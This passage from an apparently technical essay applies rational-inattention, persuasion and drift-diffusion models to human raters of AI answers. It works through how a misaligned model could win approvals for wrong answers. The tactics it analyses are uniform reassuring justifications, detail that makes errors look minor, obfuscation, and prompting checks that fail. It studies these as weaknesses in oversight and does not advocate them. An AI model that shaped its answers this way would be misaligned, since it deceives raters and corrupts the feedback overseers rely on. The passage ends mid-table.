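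The result also depends on how ties are treated. Ties made up 31% of the original comparisons, and counting each as half a win for both models weakens the result to p = 0.06. It disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal with uninformative labels. That may be so, but the theory is about voters who can't see a difference, and the result would be more convincing if it held with them included. The Arena votes are consistent with uneven attention but aren't strong evidence for it.

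### A reduced form

Xing's choice rule is a reduced form, meaning that it has the shape the theory suggests but Xing does not derive it in full. Matějka and McKay's formula gives the chance that the rater picks A in one particular state, which she didn't know in advance. If she knew that A was better by 2, she would have nothing to learn and would always pick A. The formula is therefore exact only when the quality gap is one of several she thought possible. The overall share of votes for A is an average over those possibilities.

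In the full theory, the rater's expectations and κ determine the default, as in the table for the running example. In the reduced form, Xing lets the default take any value, so it can also represent the effects of layout or answer order. This makes the rule more realistic, but it also makes defaults even harder to separate from quality.

More importantly, the theory does not explain why κ is 8 in one comparison and 1 in another. Xing lets κ vary between comparisons and works out the consequences. In this analysis, a difference is hidden because κ is assumed to be high.

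### Objections to the entropy cost

The usual cost function, mutual information, can't supply the missing explanation because it treats all differences as equally hard to see. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One pays 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. If the second state is split into two versions with identical payoffs, telling the states apart might become easier or harder, depending on what the new versions look like. But the mutual information cost implies that behaviour can't change.

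For a rater, the two versions might be a wrong answer with an absurd claim in its first line and a wrong answer with a sign error on its third page. She loses 1 for approving either, so in the running example at κ = 0.5, the theory predicts that she approves 4% of each kind. Real raters would surely catch the absurd claim more often. The theory also treats claims she can judge at a glance the same as details that take time to check, but the conjecture about brief, confident answers depends on that difference.

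Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression and prove that, within a broad family of cost functions, only the entropy cost has it. They regard it as describing an ideal kind of attention, in which only payoffs and their probabilities matter. Dean and Neligh's participants fell short of that ideal. They were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the two differences had the same effect on their pay. They also responded less strongly to higher rewards than the entropy cost predicts.

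Several other cost functions avoid these problems. In the 2022 published version of their paper, Caplin and colleagues set out three wider classes, which replace entropy with other measures of uncertainty and can still be solved by similar methods. In *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, Hébert and Woodford (2020) propose cost functions under which similar states take more attention to tell apart. A rater would then need more attention to distinguish a correct proof from the same proof with one wrong sign than to spot an absurd claim. Xing has to assume that some comparisons are hidden, but a cost function of this kind could explain why.

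Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, address another weakness. Under the entropy cost and most of its common replacements, a person almost never chooses to gather evidence that might be inconclusive. Yet a rater who searches for a source and learns nothing has made that choice. They propose a more general family of costs, part of which allows for such searches. Their choice rule still combines a weight for each option with an increasing function of its payoffs, but the function no longer has to be the exponential that produces the logit formula. In one version they interpret the weight as the option's salience, so the rule keeps something like the default.

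The shape of that function matters for Xing's results. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that for given prior beliefs, a suitable information cost can produce the choice probabilities of any model in which people add random noise to each option's value. One such model is probit, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. Under probit, a gap of 1 can give log odds of 1.67, while a gap of 2 gives 3.76, more than double. Three answers with qualities 2, 1 and 0 would then fail the cycle test even if raters gave every pair the same attention. Real votes may therefore fail the test because the wrong curve was chosen rather than because attention was uneven, which is another reason for caution about the Arena result.

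A large gap that raters barely notice can produce the same vote split as a small gap they see clearly. This confusion between hidden and close comparisons does not depend on which function links the visible gap to the vote.

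## What persuades a rater who rations attention

So far, the rater who rations her attention has examined answers that nobody designed to win her approval. A misaligned sender that designs its justifications to win it has to account for the fact that she will read them only if she expects reading to be worth the effort. It may therefore need to tell her more than it would tell a rater for whom reading takes no effort.

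### When reading takes effort

Arithmetic shows this in the running example. The figures in this section are illustrative calculations, not estimates of how real raters behave. As before, 30% of answers are correct, and the rater gains 1 for approving a correct answer and loses 1 for approving an incorrect one. Now suppose that reading a justification lowers her payoff by k, whatever it contains, and that she must decide whether to read it before seeing it. If she doesn't read it, she rejects the answer.

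The sender lets every correct answer pass, along with a share q of the wrong ones. If she reads and approves whatever passes, she gets 0.3 − 0.7q on average before subtracting her effort. She reads only if this is at least k, so the sender can pass at most

q = (0.3 − k) / 0.7

With k = 0 this is the 3/7 from the free-attention case. With k = 0.1 it falls to 2/7.

| Reading cost k | Wrong answers that pass, of 700 | Approved, of 1,000 | Share of approvals that are wrong |
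|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Above 0.3 | Makes no difference | 0 | None |

The sender gives up just enough wrong approvals to offset the rater's effort, so her net gain is still zero. But her recorded choices become more accurate as reading gets harder, until k passes 0.3. Beyond that, even a justification that exposed every error wouldn't be worth reading, so she rejects everything.

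If a more accurate model gets 60% of answers right, the rater approves by default and gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 without reading. Full disclosure would raise this to 0.6, so she would read for any k below 0.4, but approvals would fall from 1,000 to 600. A misaligned sender therefore does best with a justification that doesn't help the rater tell correct answers from wrong ones, whether it is one confident sentence or three pages of background. She then approves all 1,000 answers, including the 400 wrong ones.

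Real raters can also read some answers and skip others. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, Dall'Ara (2024) lets the receiver choose a level of effort, which is the probability that she takes in the sender's message. Receivers differ in how hard they find this and how good their alternative to approving is, and the sender knows neither. An undecided receiver gains most from reading, because a message is unlikely to change the mind of someone who is nearly certain. Receivers also make more effort when the message is more informative. Dall'Ara cites consistent evidence from studies in which more informative advertisements left people more aware of the product.

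In this model quality can take any value between 0 and 1, and the sender often does best with upper censorship. The sender reveals the exact quality of every answer below some threshold and gives every answer above it the same message, so the rater can't tell an excellent answer from a passable one. Dall'Ara proves that this is optimal when the raters' alternatives cluster around one typical value. He also finds that the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, as in the table.

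He also shows that the sender gains nothing by offering different messages to different kinds of receiver, since one well-chosen rule can produce the same effort and choices from each kind as tailored messages would. If this holds for raters, a model trained on many people's pooled votes wouldn't need to know who was reading to persuade them.

### A rater who chooses what to notice

A rater who does read still has to decide what to look at closely. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, a model they first circulated in 2018, put this decision at the centre of persuasion. Events happen in this order:

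1. The sender commits to a rule that assigns a signal, here a justification, to each state. The state s is what the rater would gain by approving, so it is negative when she ought to reject. In a comparison, s is the quality gap between an answer and its rival.
2. The rater learns the rule, but not the case in hand, and decides how closely to attend to each signal she might see.
3. A signal arrives and she forms a perception of it, which may be mistaken.
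4. She approves and gets s, or rejects and gets 0.

An aligned sender wants her to get the best s she can, but doesn't count the effort she spends on getting it.

Her attention cost is proportional to the mutual information between the signal and her perception of it. Bloedel and Segal split this into two parts:

I(signal; perception) = I(state; perception) + I(signal; perception | state)

The first term on the right is what she learns about the answer. The last term is the effort she spends following differences unrelated to quality between justifications. In the free-attention scheme, telling a pass from a visible flaw takes 0.97 bits, of which only 0.28 concern correctness. She spends the other 0.69 tracking which wrong answers happened to pass. Counting both terms is reasonable because raters put effort into the text in front of them whether or not it bears on the truth.

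When attention is free, the sender loses nothing by replacing its justification with a bare recommendation to approve or reject, because the receiver always follows it. Bloedel and Segal show that this no longer holds when attention takes effort, because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation. If the sender kept using the scheme that suits free attention, the receiver would ignore it entirely once reading took any effort.

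The running example shows how a misaligned sender adapts. As in the previous section, κ is the rater's attention cost per nat, but it now applies to following the justification.

| Attention cost κ | Wrong answers the sender passes, of 700 | Approved, of 1,000 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 349 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 237 | 28 |
| Above 1.18 | Makes no difference | 0 | 0 |

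At κ = 0.2, the sender passes 400 answers. The rater approves 347 of them, along with 2 of the 600 that have a visible flaw. At κ = 0.5, the sender does best by exposing every error. The rater then makes the same choices as when she examined the answers herself.

Bloedel and Segal find that this tendency extends beyond the two-state case. Aligned and misaligned senders both provide more information to attract attention, and disclosure tends to become more informative when attention takes more effort. On this view, a rater who finds reading tiring gets more honest justifications than one who never tires, as long as she doesn't give up reading altogether.

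### Why an aligned sender simplifies

If an answer can only be right or wrong, an aligned sender does best by disclosing everything and letting the rater take what she needs. Bloedel and Segal give examples with three or more states where the sender does better by withholding something. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the sender should give a definite recommendation in extreme cases, where the right choice matters most, and full details in intermediate cases, where the options are close.

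Suppose a rater compares answers A and B with κ = 1, and that A is better by 6, better by 2, worse by 2 or worse by 6, all equally likely. By symmetry she has no default, so her log odds of picking A equal the gap. If the sender reveals the exact gap, she picks the worse answer 11.9% of the time when the gap is 2 and 0.2% of the time when it is 6. If the sender reveals only which answer is better, the average gap given either message is 4, and she picks the worse answer 1.8% of the time whether the actual gap is 2 or 6.

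| What the sender reveals | Average error rate | Average loss from errors | Attention used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact gap | 6.1% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Only which answer is better | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The rater is more careful with the smaller gaps because, as far as she knows, any of them could be a 6. Her decisions improve, but her total burden, which is the loss from errors plus the attention she uses, rises from 0.63 to 0.68. An aligned sender in this model ignores that increase.

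Merging close cases does not help in the same way. If the gaps are 0.5 and 2, merging them raises the average loss from 0.21 to 0.28. The larger gap doesn't raise the average enough to keep her attentive, so she makes more errors in the case where each error does more harm. The sender should therefore distinguish close cases from one another.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei reach a related result in *Attention Management* (2020), where a well-meaning sender also ignores the effort of processing information. They show that full disclosure is best in every such decision problem if and only if there is just one issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may withhold information about one so that the reader attends to another. For example, if an answer about a medicine leaves out the drug's history, a rater might examine the dose more closely.

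A short justification can therefore be an attempt to help the rater decide well. The reason to withhold information depends on the rater being able to choose how much total attention to give. Bloedel and Segal find that an aligned sender could always disclose everything if the rater's attention capacity were fixed.

### Why a misaligned sender adds detail

A misaligned sender, however, can gain by giving more detail about answers the rater should reject. Bloedel and Segal find that such a sender uses detailed messages to exploit the rater's inattention and induce mistakes.

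Suppose there are 1,000 good answers, 1,000 slightly bad ones and 1,000 seriously bad ones. Approving a good answer gains the rater 2, approving a slightly bad one loses 1 and approving a seriously bad one loses 3. Again κ = 1. One sender attaches the same warning to all the bad answers, while the other makes clear how bad each one is.

| Sender's policy | Good answers approved | Slightly bad answers approved | Seriously bad answers approved |
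|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning for all bad answers | 743 | 50 | 50 |
| Warnings that show how bad each answer is | 770 | 143 | 22 |

When the warnings differ, the rater spends less effort telling slightly bad answers from good ones, because approving a slightly bad one does her little harm. She catches more of the serious errors, but the increase in minor errors she misses is larger, so wrong approvals rise from 100 to 165. Her total mistakes, including the good answers she rejects, rise from 357 to 395. The sender gains about 90 approvals.

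The rater is no worse off. She could have ignored the difference between the warnings, and most of her extra mistakes are minor. But a reward model counts a minor mistaken approval the same as any other approval, so training would still favour the detailed policy.

This counts against the conjecture that limited attention favours brevity. If raters ration attention according to the effort it takes, a misaligned sender wants to withhold detail about only some answers. Dall'Ara describes the best rule in Bloedel and Segal's main model as an upper censorship, like the one in his own. It attaches the same reassuring message to every answer above a quality threshold, including some that the rater would reject if she knew their quality, and gives detail about those below. The conjecture fits the uniform message much better than the detail.

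### When the rater can look beyond the justification

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the rater's effort depends on how closely she follows the justification. In a model by Dong Wei (2021), it depends instead on how much she learns about the answer itself, and the justification limits how much she can learn. Wei's model has two states, like the running example. According to Dall'Ara's summary, the sender's best rule uses only two messages, and the rater attends to them fully because they contain nothing she would prefer to ignore. With κ = 0.2, the misaligned sender wins about 44% approval in Wei's model, compared with 35% in Bloedel and Segal's. The rater no longer spends effort tracking which wrong answers happened to pass, so the sender has less effort to make worthwhile for her.

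The rater in Wei's model doesn't always benefit when attention takes less effort. Matysková and Montes explain why in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (2021). A receiver who finds attention almost effortless will process nearly anything, so the sender gives her very little useful information. A receiver who is somewhat reluctant to read gets more, because the sender knows she will ignore an uninformative justification.

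In Matysková and Montes' own model, the receiver reads the sender's message without effort, then decides whether to investigate further, which takes attention. She resembles a rater who reads an answer quickly and wonders whether to look up its sources. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which the receiver never investigates, because the sender can tell her in advance whatever it expects her to find out and get the same result.

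The threat of research still constrains the sender, which must leave her confident enough not to check. With the entropy cost, the running example requires her to believe that a passing answer is correct with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^(−1/κ))

| Cost of her own research, κ | Confidence she needs in order not to check | Wrong answers approved, of 700 | Rater's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
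| Research impossible | 50% | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 182 | +118 |
| 1 | 73% | 110 | +190 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 41 | +259 |

At κ = 1, the rater never checks anything, but her ability to check still prevents 190 wrong approvals per 1,000 answers. If raters understood the sender this well, we couldn't judge the value of web search or other research tools by how often raters used them.

Matysková and Montes prove that when there are two states and two actions, easier research always helps the receiver, provided the sender gains from persuasion. With more actions, it can hurt her. In their example, the state is −1 or 1, and she chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. If she is sure of the state, she prefers −2 or 2, but the sender prefers −1 or 1 and so leaves her partly in doubt. When research becomes easier, the sender has to leave her in more doubt, because if she were already fairly sure, she would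 now investigate and choose an extreme. Once research is easy enough, no amount of doubt keeps her from the extremes, and the sender discloses everything.

Many rating tasks use a graded scale, such as the six-point scale in HelpSteer3-Preference. But a model gains from a strong verdict in its favour, so it has no obvious incentive to argue for a mild one. This kind of harm may therefore be rare in rating.

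A more important difference from the theory may be that raters cannot choose checks of any precision, whereas Matysková and Montes assume that the receiver can. When she has only one possible check, with a fixed fee and a fixed accuracy, they find that the sender can sometimes do better by leading her to use it. Looking up a citation is such a check. It takes several minutes and confirms that the paper exists, but may reveal little about whether the answer interprets it correctly. A model could therefore gain by encouraging checks that often fail to catch its wrong answers.

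### Two answers side by side

A rater comparing two answers can get information from both. Jain and Whitmeyer (2019), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study two senders who each want the receiver to choose them. Each commits to a rule for disclosing its own quality, which is either high or low and independent of the other's. The receiver can look at one sender and then the other, process as much as she likes of what each discloses, and choose a sender she hasn't looked at. Her attention cost grows with the square of the change in her belief.

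Suppose that each of two answers is correct with probability 0.3, and that the rater gets 1 for picking a correct answer and loses d² in effort for moving her belief by d. If everything about both answers is disclosed, she should read only one, stopping when she believes its chance of being correct is either 0.55 or 0.05. She picks it if she reaches 0.55, and otherwise picks the other answer without reading it. She then picks a correct answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 30% if she read neither, and her effort averages about 0.06.

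If the answer the rater planned to read no longer shows its errors, she can read the other one and do just as well. Each answer still has an even chance of winning, so hiding errors doesn't help. Jain and Whitmeyer show that, when learning takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium where the receiver (here, the rater) learns as much as she would if she controlled the disclosure. When learning takes little effort, she may want to learn about both senders, so one can't fully replace the other, and full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. A single sender facing the same kind of receiver always restricts what she learns.

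This is encouraging for comparisons, but the incentive to disclose is weak. In the example, concealing does not change how often a response wins, so a training process that favours whatever wins more often would not move a model towards disclosure.

The two answers also need to be independent. Developers often compare answers from the same model, which may contain the same error and justify it the same way. Comparing them then tells the rater little, and she can pick the better answer when both are wrong. Comparing answers from different developers' models might tell her more, if their errors differ.

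### Making an answer harder to check

A sender can also influence how much effort learning takes, for instance by organising an answer clearly or burying the main step in jargon. Linhares and Monte (2025), in *Strategic Obfuscation*, study a firm that sends no messages and only sets the attention cost κ for a consumer deciding whether to buy its product. The firm can make learning effortless, impossible or anything in between, but must choose κ before it knows whether the product is good.

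When there are two states and two actions, the firm's best choice depends on the consumer's default and on how much she loses from a mistake. Replacing the consumer with a rater gives three cases:

| Rater's situation | Sender's best choice | Approved, of 1,000 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of answers correct, wrong approval loses 1 | Make checking impossible | 1,000 | 400 |
| 30% correct, wrong approval loses 1 | Make checking free | 300 | 0 |
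| 30% correct, wrong approval loses 0.5 | Make checking moderately hard (κ ≈ 0.63) | 368 | 146 |

In the last row, the rater loses little by approving a wrong answer, so she would approve an answer without reading it if she thought it at least one-third likely to be correct. She puts the chance at 30%, just short of that. Partial checking leads her to approve on fairly weak evidence. Linhares and Monte call a consumer in this position skeptical, and prove that the firm chooses a moderate level of difficulty only for this type. If the loss from a mistake becomes large enough, the firm does best by making learning effortless. A rater with more to lose from a wrong approval could therefore face clearer answers, because she would no longer approve the unclear ones.

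Compulsory disclosure doesn't necessarily have this effect. Linhares and Monte point out that a firm can comply and still add as much pointless information as it likes. If raters' guidelines required reasons and citations, an AI model could comply with material that takes longer to read but doesn't help raters judge the answer. But leaving out a source can also make a claim harder to check, so Linhares and Monte's model gives no general reason to expect long answers rather than short ones.

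The firm chooses the difficulty before it knows the quality, so the consumer can't infer quality from difficulty. An AI model may not meet this condition. If its wrong answers tend to be more convoluted than its correct ones, an attentive rater could learn to distrust convoluted answers. The model would then do better to make all its answers equally hard to check.

### What carries over to AI answers

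In Bloedel and Segal's model, the detail in a message depends on how many cases it lets the rater distinguish, not on its length. "Probably right, but the second step may fail for negative numbers" is more detailed in this sense than three pages of fluent explanation that a model would attach equally to right and wrong answers. The finding that misaligned senders use detail therefore doesn't imply that they write long answers. How real raters respond to length is an empirical question.

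The entropy cost also doesn't depend on how a sender presents its information. Bloedel and Segal note that the sender's "language" can matter under other cost functions. Bloedel adds that it may then be best to simplify or complicate the presentation without changing the information, even by altering a colour or font. The brevity conjecture is largely about this kind of presentation, so these models can't address it unless the attention cost depends on presentation.

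A larger difficulty is that all these receivers know how the sender behaves. In the first table, the sender passes 200 wrong answers at k = 0.1 instead of 300 because the receiver would otherwise stop reading. But suppose a rater only assumes that the sender passes 200, and training gradually raises the number to 600. She will keep reading and approving, so the model will get 900 approvals per 1,000 answers, 600 of them for wrong answers. Nothing restrains the model until she learns how often the answers it passes are wrong, and she may never learn this if no one tells her which approvals were mistaken.

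Raters can also make the opposite error. If they have learned to expect empty justifications, they may skip useful ones too. A model that began to disclose more would then gain little reward at first, and training might undo the change before raters noticed it.

The protection that a rater's own research provides has the same weakness, because it depends on the sender fearing a check that the rater rarely or never makes. With real raters, training can respond only to checks that affect the labels. If no rater follows up a type of citation, the labels will contain no penalty for inventing one, however easy it would have been to check.

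Some of the predicted behaviour doesn't require raters to know the rule. They may let small flaws through more often than large ones because small flaws are harder to notice or seem less important. A model trained on their choices would then learn to make its errors look minor. For example, it might present an unsupported assumption as a technical caveat, and the rater could read and understand the caveat and still approve the answer.

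## Second view: raters work against a fixed clock

On the second view, raters face a capacity limit on attention rather than a choice about how much effort to make. A rater who rations her own attention can always take more care when a comparison seems important, but a hard timer can take that choice away. When the time runs out, the software moves on, however serious the mistake she was looking for.

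### Raising the stakes

Suppose a rater chooses between two similar-looking answers and gains g by picking the better one instead of the worse one. If each nat of information she processes lowers her payoff by 1, then under the logit rule from the first view, the log odds that she picks the better answer are g. A second rater finds attention effortless but can process only 0.16 bits per comparison, the amount the first rater uses when g is 1.

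| Gain from picking the better answer | Bits used by the rater with an attention cost | How often she is right | How often the rater with a capacity limit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 98% | 73% |

A bonus for accuracy would improve the first rater's work but not the second's. A real rater on a timer probably behaves like both, stopping early on comparisons that hardly matter and running out of time on ones that do. The limit affects her only when she would have liked to continue, so the first view better describes the lawyers, who rarely came near their time limit.

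However, a timer limits how many seconds a rater has, while Sims's capacity limit is measured in bits. How much a rater learns in ten seconds depends on how much there is to find.

### Evidence before a deadline

Psychologists often explain quick choices with drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until she decides. On average the evidence moves towards the better answer at a steady rate μ, called the drift, but each moment's impression is partly random. After t seconds the total is

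E(t) = μt + σB(t)

Here B(t) is Brownian motion, a running total of random noise, and σ sets how strong the noise is. Suppose a deadline stops the rater at time T, and she picks whichever answer the evidence favours. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, point out that the total at a fixed time follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μT and its standard deviation is σ√T. The rater is right if the total falls on the correct side of zero, which happens with probability

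Φ(μT / σ√T) = Φ(d√T), where d = μ/σ

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and d is the strength of evidence per unit of noise. The drift grows with T and the noise only with √T, so more time always helps, but by less and less.

Suppose a rater compares a flawed answer with a sound one. As illustrative values, d is 0.1 per root second when the flaw is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible.

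| Time before the deadline | Picks the sound answer, hidden flaw | Picks the sound answer, visible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 62% | 94% |
| 60 seconds | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 seconds | 96% | Over 99.9% |

When the evidence is one-fifth as strong, the rater needs 25 times as long to reach the same accuracy. To be right 95% of the time, they need 11 seconds for the visible flaw and four and a half minutes for the hidden one.

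A short time limit therefore adds noise and also changes how much each flaw affects the votes. Suppose an AI model's answer would get half the votes against the sound answer if it had no flaw. With ten seconds per comparison, fixing the visible flaw raises its share by 44 points, from 6% to 50%, while fixing the hidden flaw raises it by only 12 points, from 38% to 50%. With five minutes, the gains are almost the same, at 50 points for the visible flaw and 46 for the hidden one.

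Less time weakens all the evidence in the same proportion, because √T multiplies both values of d. But the visible flaw gives the rater far more evidence than she needs, so she can lose most of it and still choose correctly.

When raters have less time, factors that don't build up as they read also gain influence. In log odds, the hidden flaw counts against an answer by about 0.5 after ten seconds and 3.1 after five minutes. Suppose raters also prefer the flawed answer by 1, perhaps because they like its layout. If this preference adds to the log odds, 38% of them pick the sound answer after ten seconds and 89% after five minutes.

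In ten seconds, the rater's choice gives about 0.68 bits about which answer has the visible flaw and 0.04 bits about which has the hidden one. A fixed clock is therefore a different constraint from a fixed number of bits. It also accounts for the fact, which the entropy cost misses, that some errors take longer to see than others that matter just as much. The model doesn't explain why they take longer, because d is an assumption, much as κ is in Xing's analysis.

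Raters who all stop at a deadline also make choices that follow the probit model, so their votes can fail the cycle test even if they attend equally well to every pair.

### When the rater decides when to stop

A rater without a hard timer can stop when she feels sure enough. In the standard drift-diffusion model, she stops when the evidence for either answer reaches a threshold a, which is higher for more cautious people. If the noise is 1, so that the drift equals d, two formulas follow:

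chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average time = (a/d) · tanh(ad)

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula, with d in place of the quality gap and 2a as the multiplier. The second implies that she spends longer on harder comparisons. With a threshold of 10, she spends an average of 20 seconds on the visible flaw and is almost always right. She spends an average of 76 seconds on the hidden flaw and is right 88% of the time.

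If an employer instead set a hard timer of 48 seconds for each, her total working time would be the same, but her accuracy on the hidden flaw would fall to 76%. Her accuracy on the visible flaw would barely improve.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out when someone should stop deliberating if each second carries the same penalty. She should continue only while the expected improvement in her choice is worth more than the delay. If she already knows how far apart the options are and only needs to learn which is better, the best rule is to stop once the evidence for one option reaches a constant threshold.

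A rater usually doesn't know how much two answers differ in quality. If she has read for a long time and the evidence still favours neither, the answers are probably about equally good, and it matters little which she picks. New evidence also shifts her beliefs less as evidence accumulates. In this version of the model, the threshold eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t.

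A shrinking threshold makes slow decisions less accurate. The odds that a decision is right depend on the threshold at the moment she stops:

odds of being right = e^(δ·b(t)/α²)

Here δ is the true gap, b(t) is the threshold at time t, and α is the noisiness of her information. If the exponent is 3 early on, the odds are 20 to 1 and she is right 95% of the time. If the threshold later falls to a third of its early level, the exponent is 1 and she is right 73% of the time.

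Comparisons also differ in difficulty, and the easy ones tend to finish early, which leaves the hard ones among the slow decisions. Longer thinking provides more information, but Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these two effects outweigh that benefit on average, as long as the person's expectations about the options are correct.

A manager who shortens the timer could make labels less accurate, even if fast labels have been more accurate than slow ones. The fast labels are accurate because those raters had already seen enough. Forcing the others to stop early would give them less evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which slower choices were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when experimenters rewarded speed.

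The pattern can also reverse across raters. A rater who is more reluctant to take extra time will decide sooner and be less accurate at any given stopping time. Fudenberg and colleagues note that on some reasoning problems, people who answer faster are more often wrong. The quickest rater on a project may therefore be the least accurate, even if each rater's own quick labels are her best.

Even for a single rater, a fast decision doesn't show whether the comparison was easy or hard. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, shows that people should decide quickly when a problem is very easy and also when it is very hard, because thinking longer about a very hard problem would reveal too little to be worth the time. The table applies his model to a rater who values picking the better answer as much as ten minutes of her time, and who can tell in advance how hard the comparison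 is. It adds a buried flaw, which is five times harder to detect than the hidden one.

| Flaw | d | Average time she takes | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.5 | 11 seconds | 99.7% |
| Hidden | 0.1 | 81 seconds | 89% |
| Buried | 0.02 | 9 seconds | 53% |

She gives up on the comparison with the buried flaw slightly sooner than she decides the one with the visible flaw. A longer time limit would not help, because she stops long before the current one. A developer who saw only her times would struggle to tell the two comparisons apart.

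Gonçalves also finds that more able people are faster on simple problems and slower on very complex ones, because thinking for longer helps them. An employer who assumes slow raters are weak could lose the people most likely to find a hidden flaw.

He suggests measuring difficulty by paying people one extra cent for choosing a particular option and seeing how much more often they choose it. The cent has more influence when a problem is complex, because people are less sure which option is better. A developer could try this on a small set of comparisons kept out of training. The cent would probably also have a strong effect when two options are nearly equal, so the test might separate hidden flaws from obvious ones but not from close calls.

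### Response times and gaze

Votes alone can't separate the quality gap from attention and defaults. Xing looked for more information in an existing experiment where the true gaps are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set each bar's distance from the target, so the gap between the two ran from 0 to 3 in either direction. They also recorded response times and where people looked.

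People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, as expected, because the closer bar is equally likely to be on either side whatever the gap's size. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice did, but at that rate it would still take at least 29 trials to gather one bit.

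The participants also differed greatly in sensitivity. The fitted curves imply that when one bar was closer by a single step, the least sensitive person chose it 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. Xing treats all such differences as differences in the attention multiplier, whether they come from effort or eyesight.

Gaze behaved somewhat like a default. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as the effect of one step in the true gap. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

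Other researchers have built response times into methods for learning preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a relationship that follows from the two threshold formulas above. With choices coded as +1 and −1,

d / a = average choice / average time

Suppose every rater prefers A to B after about 20 seconds and C to D after about 10. Both votes are unanimous, but the formula implies that the gap between C and D is twice as large as the gap between A and B. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, using both choices and times consistently found the best option more reliably than using choices alone. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results don't test whether real people do.

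In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the idea to reward models that learn from existing data. A simple version first estimates the average time for each comparison, and mistakes in that estimate carry over into the reward. They add a correction term that cancels these mistakes to a first approximation. In their experiments, including one on preferences between images, the method beat learning from choices alone.

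They also prove that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the reward when using choices alone, but only polynomially when using response times as well. For a single comparison repeated many times, their formulas imply that adding response times helps little when raters disagree. Using choices alone takes about 18% more labels to measure the reward gap equally well if 73% of raters pick the same answer, and about 34 times as many if 99.8% do.

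So response times help most when nearly everyone already agrees. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* likewise finds that they add little when preferences are weak. They are therefore less useful for finding hidden flaws, which also split raters' votes.

A more basic problem is that two answers, unlike two bars, may not differ by as much as they appear to. Suppose one answer is better by 2, but raters gather evidence at only 0.05 per second for each unit of difference. Another is better by only 0.2, but raters gather evidence at 0.5 per second for each unit. The drift is 0.1 in both cases, so with a threshold of 10, raters pick the better answer 88% of the time and take 76 seconds on average. Xing argues that response times make it possible to tell a near tie from a large gap that raters failed to resolve. In this model, that is true only if raters can see large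 gaps more easily than small ones.

*ResponseRank* (2025) takes faster choices to mean stronger preferences. If raters give up quickly on buried flaws, as Gonçalves's model predicts, a reward model trained on this assumption would treat their near-random choices as strong preferences.

Two theoretical papers use response times to deal with disagreement between raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate the average strength of preference when developers don't know who gave which label. Suppose two-thirds of raters slightly prefer A (a drift of 0.1) and the rest strongly prefer B (a drift of 0.5). At a threshold of 10, A wins 59% of the votes, although the average drift favours B. Response times can reveal the average preference for B, because the raters who prefer B decide in 20 seconds and the others take 76. *In-Context Reward Adaptation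 for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only people's choices cannot always adapt to a new type of person, and that adding response times solves this problem. Both papers assume that people follow the drift-diffusion model, in which a fast choice can't be the result of skimming.

### From bars on a screen to written answers

Most of the evidence for drift-diffusion comes from choices that take a few seconds, where people can see everything relevant at once. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) extends this evidence to moves in a board game, which require thinking ahead. Players stopped earlier when the evidence for a move was stronger, as the model predicts. Choosing a move is closer to checking an argument, but a player still doesn't have to spend several minutes reading the board before starting to think about the move.

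The model includes a period called non-decision time, in which the person takes in the options before any evidence arrives. For pictures, researchers often treat this time as fixed, which is reasonable when every picture takes about as long to see, but Sawarni and colleagues note that with language it may depend on the text. At 240 words a minute, two 400-word answers take 100 seconds longer to read than two 200-word answers. That is more than the 56-second difference between the visible and hidden flaws in the threshold example. Unless a developer subtracts reading time, comparisons between long answers will look close.

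Length matters more under a fixed clock because reading leaves less time for judging. Suppose the limit is five minutes, the prompt is 50 words, the hidden flaw is the same, and the rater starts to weigh the evidence only after reading everything once.

| Length of each answer | Time left after reading | Picks the sound answer |
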